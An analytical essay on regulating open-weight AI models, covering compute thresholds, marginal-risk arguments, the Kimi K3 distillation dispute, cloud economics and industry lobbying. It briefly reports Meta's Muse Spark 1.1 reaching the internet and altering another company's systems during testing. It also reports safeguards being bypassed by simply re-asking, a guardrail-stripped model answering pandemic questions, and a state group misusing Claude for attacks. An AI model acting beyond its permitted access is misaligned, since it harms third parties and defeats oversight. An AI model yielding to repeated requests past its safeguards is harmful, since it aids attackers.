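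10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

K3 would therefore have crossed the European threshold at about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what Moonshot used for its earlier model Kimi K2. It would have needed ten times as many to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. The estimate leaves out later stages of training, but K3, the strongest open model of that July, was probably exempt from California's law.

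Developers of open models above the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold must meet all the systemic-risk duties, but the Act does not forbid them to publish the weights. Legislators wrote in a recital that they especially wanted early notice of planned open releases, because developers may find it harder to comply after release.

### The safety case and the marginal-risk argument

The safety case for limits starts from the fact that developers cannot take back weights once they release them. This is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, since the developer can still publish the weights later.

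Safeguards on published models are also weak. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks in UK AISI's tests, the testers simply asked again a few times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model whose guardrails had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered.

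That demonstration does not show whether the answer would have helped a criminal more than a textbook or a closed model would. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and co-authors made this comparison central to the debate by arguing that regulators should look at marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. In their framework, an analyst first specifies a threat, then establishes how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work against it. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states any assumptions.

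"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found too little existing research to measure the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse. In its own examples, it judged that risk low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which are hard to stop and had become easy to produce with open image generators. The marginal risk argument can therefore support restrictions as well as oppose them. SB 1047 used a simple version of it by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

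Their answer on hacking is out of date because open models have become much more capable. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In 2026, UK AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

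*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven. In a separate test on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the network attack or the Chrome tasks.

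The simulated network had no active defenders, so K3 would do worse against a well-protected company. But the comparison with closed models probably understates how much K3 adds to what a criminal can do, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. With those safeguards on, the stronger American models may refuse a criminal's requests, and their developers may be watching, whereas K3 is weaker but will help.

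Attackers can bypass closed models' safeguards, though. The *International AI Safety Report* says that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time within ten attempts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic noticed and banned the accounts, which nobody could have done if the group had been running downloaded weights.

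The marginal-risk argument has a weakness when regulators apply it to one release at a time. K3 adds a limited amount to GLM-5.2, and the next open model may add only a little to K3. Each release could pass even if the series as a whole gave criminals a dangerous ability they could not have got otherwise. A regulator could avoid this problem by also comparing each model with what was available before any open model had that ability.

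The comparison should also include the benefits of releasing weights. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models, closed American models refused to analyse the malicious code. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) explains that the company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken days. Defenders may not gain as much in biology, where someone might release a virus long before anyone could produce a vaccine.

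The case for stopping K3's release was weak. Before Moonshot published the weights, Mowshowitz, who worries a lot about open models, estimated a 10% chance that people would regret the release and a 2% chance that it was a rather serious mistake. The case is stronger for an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which could carry out attacks on its own at scale. If open models lag closed ones by a few months, defenders have only that long to prepare.

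### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, American officials accused the company of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can save a developer a lot of computation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration treated small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but called distillation theft when companies used fraudulent accounts or broke a developer's terms on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

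Moonshot denied the accusation. The dates make the claim about Fable 5 doubtful. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, and the government's directive kept it offline from 12 June until July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks to use it. Just Security reported that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought Fable 5 had probably played no part. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, who had since joined OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. Mowshowitz thought Moonshot had clearly distilled Claude to some extent, but that this was far from the whole explanation.

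Other Chinese labs may depend more heavily on distillation. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* covers Anthropic's earlier accusations against DeepSeek and two other labs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with Z.ai's plans, who said in November that better defences against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model. If so, distillation helps open developers keep up, and stopping it would widen the closed labs' lead.

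Some officials wanted to go beyond punishing distillation and restrict the models themselves. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four measures that the administration had considered and dropped the year before:

- adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect cut off American users without a licence
- a security advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office
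- an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

Interest in such measures revived after K3. The hosting order would have come close to a cloud ban, because few companies would guarantee the security of a model they had not built. Export controls are poorly suited to weights that anyone can already download. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the administration also considered sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, then backed off after industry protests.

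An advisory could have had much of the same effect without any new rule. Business Insider quotes a post in which Ball guessed that the administration would eventually decide its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. If a security agency warned about hidden weaknesses in these models, a bank would probably stop using them rather than justify their use to its regulator. A start-up with no such regulator could keep using them. The agency would not have to prove its warning in court, and the developer would have no obvious way to appeal.

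Many people read Ball's post as a request from OpenAI for protection. Mowshowitz points out that Ball was predicting what the administration would do and opposed a ban on Chinese models. Ball later explained what had gone wrong with the post, given the new job, and set out a position on open source that started from a deep love of openness. Lambert's *Kimi K3*, published in Interconnects, also describes Ball as personally supportive of open models.

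Ball had nevertheless argued that open models discourage investment in AI and would lead to "AI communism". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that customers switching to a cheaper product is just competition. Ball's argument is about how to pay for frontier models and includes no safety reason for restricting open ones. The post is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted official warnings, but it shows how easily a government could discourage open models without banning them.

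### Anthropic's conditions and Masnick's objection

On the day Moonshot published the weights, Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, he wrote, but would not stop criminals. He supported three other measures:

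- tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones

Masnick (2026), in the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that this amounted to banning the conditions that make good open models possible. He objected mainly to the distillation measure. He reasoned that a safety test would catch a dangerous ability however the developer had produced it, so a crackdown on distillation would hold back cheaper competitors without improving safety. He accepted that testing had legitimate purposes but warned that mandatory tests could become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies could afford.

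Masnick is right that testing makes the distillation measure largely unnecessary for preventing misuse by criminals. But Amodei's main reason for the measure was that an authoritarian government might build stronger models than the United States and use them for war or repression. Testing before public release would not help with a model that an army kept secret. It is uncertain whether distillation matters much for this danger, since Amodei himself wrote that it could not bring China level with the United States.

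Of the three measures, only the testing requirement would affect an American company that trains its own open models, such as Nvidia or Reflection AI, because it could still buy chips and would not need to distil a competitor's model without permission. A Chinese lab could face all three. Since many of the best open models come from China, Amodei's programme would probably leave customers with fewer good ones, even though none of the measures is directed at openness. This would not amount to a ban, but it would help Anthropic commercially.

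For American open developers, the consequences of failing the test matter most. Amodei wrote that testing should settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer. If those methods work, an open developer could correct a failed model and test it again. Otherwise, the developer would have to keep the weights private. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, found Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

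### What governments have done since July

The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, completed in August, treats open models more leniently than closed ones. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the unpublished text states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

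MacCarthy objects that this makes no sense for safety. During testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the newer model from the same review. He would also ban open models that fail, and enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the cloud companies. The ban would keep most businesses from using a dangerous model but would not remove copies already on private machines, so it would work much better if testing came before publication.

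Congress has concentrated on Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two stricter proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would prevent federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would keep models by ten Chinese developers, and models substantially derived from them, out of the Defense Department.

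The rule on derived models would also affect American companies. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing a product on one of Moonshot's open models, and it probably could not sell that product to the department. American developers of open models would have the same problem if they built on Chinese weights.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party compared Chinese open models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. Their recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use and penalising illicit distillation. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees singled out Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Such public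 criticism can discourage companies much as an official advisory can. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026) in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

Zhou writes that the US government had taken no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October. Anthropic had meanwhile strengthened its own defences. It said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut by 90 to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. These steps cost it some revenue and may inconvenience honest customers. But if the delay at Z.ai is a sign that such defences work, there is less need for sanctions that would also cut off American users of Chinese models.

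The chip rule that took effect on 19 November may matter more than any of these measures. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to foreign computing power, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The Chinese government could also restrict open releases. But its draft export controls of October 2026 exempt technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne.

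### Which limits have a reason tied to risk

The table compares the main limits by whom they burden and whether the danger of a model justifies the difference.

| Limit | Who bears the burden | Is there a reason tied to risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing all highly capable models before release | Both, but open models must pass without relying on safeguards | Yes, because users can remove the safeguards |
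| Reporting incidents the developer knows about | Both, about equally | Yes |
| Identifying every user or recalling every copy | Open developers, who cannot comply | Only for models too dangerous to publish |
| Liability for every modified version | Mainly open developers | Partly, if the developer could have foreseen the misuse |
| Penalties for distillation through fraudulent accounts | Developers behind the frontier, open or closed | Little for criminal misuse; some for competition between states |
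| Keeping Chinese models out of government systems | Chinese developers and suppliers that build on their models | Yes where hidden weaknesses could do serious harm, but not because the weights are open |
| Discouraging private companies from using Chinese open models | Chinese open developers and their customers | Not without evidence about the particular model |

Identification and recall duties need the most careful drafting. A law that applies them to every model above a compute threshold excludes harmless open models along with dangerous ones. A legislature that wants to stop dangerous releases should say so in the law and require evidence that the model is dangerous. Otherwise, it can limit the duties to copies the developer controls, as California's legislators did with the shutdown requirement.

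Liability could depend on what a developer knew or could reasonably have predicted before release. A developer that publishes a model after its own tests show that it can help someone make a biological weapon bears substantial responsibility. It bears much less if someone else later adds an ability that no reasonable test would have predicted. Holding developers liable in both cases would discourage open release without making them much more careful.

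Curbs on Chinese models have less to do with openness than the debate suggests. The House committees warn that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. That might justify keeping them out of a power station's control system. But a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers does not have to send any data to China, whereas a customer of a closed Chinese service does, so a ban on both would restrict the safer arrangement as much as the riskier one.

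Broad curbs on private use would also do the most to entrench the leading American labs. Start-ups warned in a July letter, quoted by the Atlantic Council, that losing access to models available abroad would "stifle competition, entrench incumbents" and raise their costs. Amodei conceded the point about competition when he argued against a ban. Just Security proposes making every capable model's access to the American market depend on the same safety tests, whatever its origin. Moonshot might refuse to take part, but British and American testers completed a preliminary assessment of K3 within a week of its release, before Moonshot had published the weights.

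## What Microsoft and Google gain from closed and open models

Curbs on open models would help OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn their money from closed ones. They would less clearly help Microsoft and Google, which sell closed models but also rent out the servers on which customers run open ones. A rule that protects their closed-model sales can hurt their server business.

### Cheap models and the demand for servers

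Two products are complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with cars and petrol. In a 2002 essay, the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that technology companies benefit from making their products' complements as cheap as possible. Server time and AI models are complements, so a company that sells only server time should gain when someone gives a good model away.

Suppose customers send a closed model a million tasks a day at $1 each. The developer keeps 60 cents per task and pays a cloud company 40 cents for server time, 10 cents of which is the cloud company's profit. Then someone releases an equally good open model that needs the same server time. Everyone switches to it, paying the cloud company 40 cents per task and the developer nothing. If the lower price triples the number of tasks, the cloud company's profit rises from $100,000 to $300,000 a day, while the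 developer loses the $600,000 a day it had been keeping.

A cloud company that also owned 27% of the developer would lose $162,000 through its stake but still gain $38,000 overall. One that owned the whole developer would lose $400,000 overall, and would break even only if the number of tasks grew sevenfold.

Microsoft is like the part-owner, since it held about 27% of OpenAI after the lab restructured in October 2025, and Google is like the sole owner, since it owns Gemini outright. By this reasoning, Google has more to lose from open models than Microsoft does.

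The example assumes that customers stay with the same cloud company, but they can run an open model on any cloud. If half the new tasks went to other clouds, the part-owner would lose $62,000 a day. OpenAI, by contrast, promised in the 2025 restructuring to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft therefore earns computing revenue from closed models that it might lose to other clouds if customers switched to open ones. Microsoft also develops its own MAI models, and would lose all the profit on any customer who left them for an open model.

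On the other hand, Microsoft sells Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, and cheaper models reduce the cost of running it. Microsoft's conduct in January 2025 reflected these mixed interests. It added DeepSeek's R1 to Azure's catalogue the same week Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had improperly taken data from OpenAI.

### Which firms publish weights

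The other large firms have simpler interests. The table shows how each earns money from AI and what it had published by December 2026.

| Firm | How it earns from AI | Weights it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Server rental, Copilot, its OpenAI stake, MAI models | Small Phi models and a modified version of DeepSeek's R1; its main MAI models are closed |
| Google | Gemini, server rental, its own chips, advertising | Gemma; Gemini is closed |
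| Amazon | Server rental, its Anthropic stake, Nova models | Little; Nova is closed |
| Meta | Advertising and its own apps | Llama; the first Muse Spark was closed, but Meta plans to publish Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and access to its models | gpt-oss; its flagship models are closed |
| Anthropic | Subscriptions and access to its models | None of its Claude models |

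Nvidia has the clearest interest in open models, because someone has to buy chips to run them. Open models also make Nvidia less dependent on a few large buyers. Amazon is in a similar position to Microsoft, as it owns part of a leading lab but earns much more from renting out servers than from its own models.

Meta does not depend on selling models, so it loses less by giving them away than OpenAI would, and free models make it harder for competitors to charge for theirs. Yet Meta withheld the weights of its first Muse Spark model in April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and depend on selling access to their models, so they gain least when models become free.

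### When a developer gains from openness

Even a company that sells models may want to open them to some extent. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice using a two-period economic model. In the first period, an incumbent developer sets a fee and decides how open to be, from providing good documentation to releasing downloadable weights. A deployer, such as the company behind the coding tool Cursor, pays the fee and adapts the incumbent's model for its own product. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model, and the deployer chooses between the two.

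Openness has two effects on the incumbent. It makes its model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. It also helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model later, since some of the published tools and information work for both. Meanwhile, the deployer gains experience with the incumbent's model, which makes it cheaper to stay. The incumbent's best strategy depends on how valuable that experience is:

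- Harvest: if experience matters little, keeping the deployer would cost too much. The incumbent opens fully, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the deployer leave.
- Defend: if experience matters more, the incumbent keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make switching harder.
- Dominate: if experience matters a great deal, the incumbent cuts its fee and becomes more open again, though not fully. Heavy early use then ties the deployer to its model.

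Xu and colleagues find that when a government requires full openness to limit entrenchment, the rule can backfire if the incumbent would otherwise choose Dominate. Full openness makes the entrant's model so attractive that the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer. The incumbent then has no reason to charge a low fee in the hope of later business, so it raises the fee. As a result, the deployer may adapt the model less in the first period, even though adaptation has become easier. Society is worse off if that loss exceeds the gain from easier adaptation of the entrant's model in the second period. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap and find that it can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with the new model.

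Customers seem to switch models easily on at least one platform. Vercel, an American company, runs a gateway that lets an application use many developers' models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) calls changing models there a "one-line change". In July 2026, three in four of Vercel's larger customers changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. The openness trap is less likely in a market like that, although customers who use a gateway may be unusually willing to switch.

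The theory is harder to apply to published weights. The incumbent in the theory can be fully open and still charge a fee, but people who download weights can often run them without paying anyone. The theory also doesn't directly cover rules that forbid openness. But under Defend, the incumbent is already limiting its openness, so a ban would affect it little and might remove competitors who publish more.

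Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) account for the lost revenue in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In their analysis, a developer that opens a model gives up direct payments but gains a better reputation and lower hosting costs. Without regulation, the developer tends to keep a strong model closed, because customers will pay for it as it is, and to open a weaker one so that other companies will improve it. Google fits this pattern, since it publishes less capable models, such as Gemma, alongside its closed ones. It would therefore have an interest in keeping Gemma exempt from any limits on open release, but little interest in protecting other companies' freedom to publish frontier models.

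### How much pressure open models exert

By most measures, the best open models were close to the best closed ones in autumn 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on an index of many tests, at 60% of its price. The same open model was two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5, at 30% of its price. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its report also lists tasks where closed models remain well ahead. On a test of professional work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Developers of both open and closed models have released newer ones since.

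Cheaper open models offer much larger savings. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence, based on usage data from Microsoft Azure and the gateway OpenRouter. The saving shrinks near the frontier. According to Vercel, customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as for DeepSeek's models.

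Use of open models grew quickly on the gateways. Their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from less than 10% in December 2025 to 36% in July 2026 and 56% in August (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). By October it had passed 70% (heise online, 2026, *Vercel-Index*). On the gateway that the data company Databricks runs for large businesses, the open models' share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

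Their share of the money is much smaller. Open models took 14% of estimated spending on Vercel's gateway in August. Closed tokens therefore cost about 7.8 times as much on average:

(86% ÷ 44%) ÷ (14% ÷ 56%) ≈ 7.8

These figures describe only part of the market. OpenRouter's data leave out developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week*. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". He writes that Amazon and Microsoft probably host a lot of open-model use, but that he has not seen them publish separate figures for it.

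Google was under the most pressure. It handled nearly 40% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in April 2026 but only 11% in July, while DeepSeek's share rose from less than 1% to about a quarter. Most of the tokens Google lost went to DeepSeek. Mozilla found that Google had received the most requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it in August. Google sells cheap, fast models that compete directly with DeepSeek's, whereas Anthropic has no models in the lowest price range.

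Anthropic still collected 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July, though it handled 30% of the tokens. Its average price per token rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of the other developers, and open models were not yet forcing it to charge less. But K3 and GLM-5.2 were the first open models to take a significant amount of work that had gone to closed labs, and they accounted for the whole increase in open models' share of spending that month.

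Based on August's figures, if open models disappeared and a tenth of their tokens moved to closed models at the average closed price, closed developers' revenue on the gateway would rise by roughly 13% (5.6 ÷ 44). The true gain might be smaller, because DeepSeek customers would probably choose the cheapest closed models. Across the whole market, it would be smaller still if gateways attract more users of open models than other channels do. Even so, a few per cent would be worth a great deal to firms with billions of dollars in revenue.

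### The Google memo of 2023

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The researcher argued that open developers, many of them building on Meta's leaked LLaMA, were making rapid progress for very little money, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good.

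Critics of containment sometimes cite the memo as evidence of motive. It does show that someone inside Google saw open models as a serious commercial threat five months before Ng accused large companies of stirring up fear to avoid competing with open models. But it was one employee's opinion, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later said he disagreed with its conclusions. The researcher also wanted Google to publish more and lead the open community, as it had with Android and Chrome, and did not suggest asking governments for restrictions. Google began publishing Gemma in February 2024.

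The memo's forecast was premature, because three years later customers were still paying Anthropic several times the average price of its competitors' models. It was more accurate about Google's own cheap models.

### Whether open models threaten the owners of servers

In *Open (for Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argue that openness does little to weaken large technology companies. An outsider can study and adapt an open model, but training one from scratch takes expensive computing that the developer usually has to rent from those same companies. Openness also doesn't reduce the high cost of the hardware needed to run a large model for many users. Publishing weights can even strengthen a large company, because outsiders improve its models for free and build their products around its standards.

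They wrote the paper after noticing that many of those lobbying hardest for open-source exemptions from AI regulation were the large technology companies that open AI was supposed to challenge. If the paper is right, companies that own servers have less need for containment rules to protect them from open models, and the charge of self-interest fits labs that sell access to models better.

How businesses use open models partly supports them. Most businesses do not want to run their own hardware, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that they will adopt open models faster than self-hosting. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure and computing as a difficulty with open models, more than named any other. Open development is also concentrated, with the 200 most popular models on Hugging Face (0.01% of the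 total) accounting for almost half of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026).

But customers can gain from open models even if they have to rent the servers. Several companies can host the same open model, so customers can switch hosts to get a better price without changing models. Specialist hosts have become large. Lambert reports that one of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day just for customers with customised models. By comparison, OpenRouter handled about 30 trillion a day in total in the week to 22 November, by Yicai Global's figures. In August, DeepSeek more than doubled the price of its output tokens. If a closed lab did that, its customers would have to pay more or change models, but when a model's weights are published, another host can offer the same model for less.

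Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, also accepts much of the criticism of large technology companies, but argues that their competition for technological leadership leads them to give away valuable things. Even partly open models can cut other firms' costs and help them build skills.

Customers have saved money so far mainly by switching to cheaper models. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July, but it would have stayed almost flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. This makes limits on open release more costly for customers, who would lose the cheaper options with no sign that closed labs would cut prices to compensate.

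Open models therefore seem to reduce the power of companies that sell models more than that of companies that own servers. Microsoft and Google both sell models and own servers, but Google depends more on its own models, while Microsoft gains more from hosting other developers' models.

### What each firm's interests predict

The table below shows what each firm would want if it cared only about profit. Compute controls affect the firms differently. Under export limits, chip sellers and cloud providers lose foreign customers, but American labs benefit because their Chinese competitors are held back. Strict security rules favour large cloud providers.

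A company that departs from its prediction reveals more about its motives than one that matches it, unless it has simply misjudged the effect.

| Firm | Licensing | Compute controls | Limits on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Support, if the threshold is high and approval is quick | Oppose export limits; support security rules for data centres | Divided; accept limits on the most capable models but oppose broad ones |
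| Google | Support light requirements that Gemini already meets; oppose delays | Oppose limits on its foreign data centres; accept curbs on Chinese developers | Support limits that exempt Gemma |
| Amazon | Mild support for models; oppose duties on hosts | Oppose export limits; support security rules for data centres | Oppose, though its Anthropic stake weakens the reason to |
| Meta | Oppose, less strongly if it keeps its best models closed | Oppose limits at home; accept curbs on Chinese developers | Oppose while it publishes its own models |
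| Nvidia | Oppose | Oppose strongly | Oppose strongly |
| OpenAI | Support, if approval is quick | Support curbs on Chinese developers; oppose anything that reduces the supply of chips to rent | Support limits that exempt gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | Support, if approval is quick | Same as OpenAI | Support, including broad limits |

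## What the lobbying record shows

A firm's record with governments shows whether it acts in line with its commercial interests. From 2022 to 2026, officials in Brussels, Washington and several American states considered rules that would affect open-weight models, and most of the large firms put their views in writing.

Federal lobbying disclosures are a poor guide to companies' views on containment proposals. A company that lobbies Congress or the executive branch must report every quarter how much it spent, which subjects and bills its lobbyists discussed and which offices they contacted. It does not have to report whether it supported or opposed a bill. The forms also leave out lobbying in the states, where much of the fight over AI safety law has taken place. Evidence of a company's position has to come from its comments, letters and testimony, which contain only what it was willing to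 say openly.

### Spending on lobbyists

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Its *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* covers 2025, and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026.

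| Firm | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | almost 6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | about 3 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | at most 3.5 | 2.0 |

The 2025 figure for Anthropic is an upper limit. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It spent about $3.5 million in that half, including the $1.56 million that Fortune (2026) reports for the first quarter.

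Meta and Nvidia, which had the clearest commercial reasons to defend open weights in 2025, spent a combined $31 million on lobbying that year. The closed labs OpenAI and Anthropic together spent at most $6.5 million. However, much of Meta's spending went to issues unrelated to model weights. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists content moderation, privacy, digital taxes and copyright among the subjects on which the biggest technology companies lobby.

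The AI labs' filings are more focused. Axios (2025) reported that in the second quarter of 2025 Anthropic lobbied on export controls, competition with China and the AI provisions of a budget bill. A year later it lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups, spent $650,000 and $790,000 on lobbying in the first two quarters of 2025, partly on rules for digital assets. It raised its lobbying budget for the full year, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

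*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million, so POGO seems to count more spending than Issue One does.

### Money for elections

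The industry's political donations are much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations to political groups ahead of the November 2026 elections. The donors were OpenAI, Anthropic and a few individuals, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of these groups are super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates.

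*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Brockman and investors in OpenAI funded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began work in August 2025. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act as a member of the New York State Assembly. Bores lost in June (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). The industry had less success in November, when most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

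Leading the Future's campaign against Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders want regulation as a barrier to rivals. The act did not apply to most start-ups. People with a financial stake in OpenAI, the leading closed lab, helped fund the campaign, alongside investors who also fund open-weight developers.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI mainly according to its use. As legislators began to add duties for developers of general-purpose models, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft argued that most of the burden should fall on companies that put the models to risky uses. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine published the following year, OpenAI objected to treating GPT-3 as a high-risk system in itself. In May 2023, eight days after asking American senators for a licensing system,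 Altman told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark within days.

Open-weight developers also lobbied for lighter rules. Mistral, a French start-up known for publishing its models' weights, opposed binding duties on general-purpose models with the help of Cédric O, a former French minister who advised the company and held shares in it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with codes of conduct. That July, Microsoft-owned GitHub had joined Hugging Face and several nonprofits in asking for better protection for open-source developers.

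The final EU AI Act included a partial exemption for open-source models and duties for the most powerful models. In February 2024, weeks after EU governments approved the text, Mistral released a closed flagship model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt that Mistral had used openness and European independence to argue for rules that also suited Microsoft. A company's lobbying for open source is therefore weak evidence that it will stay open.

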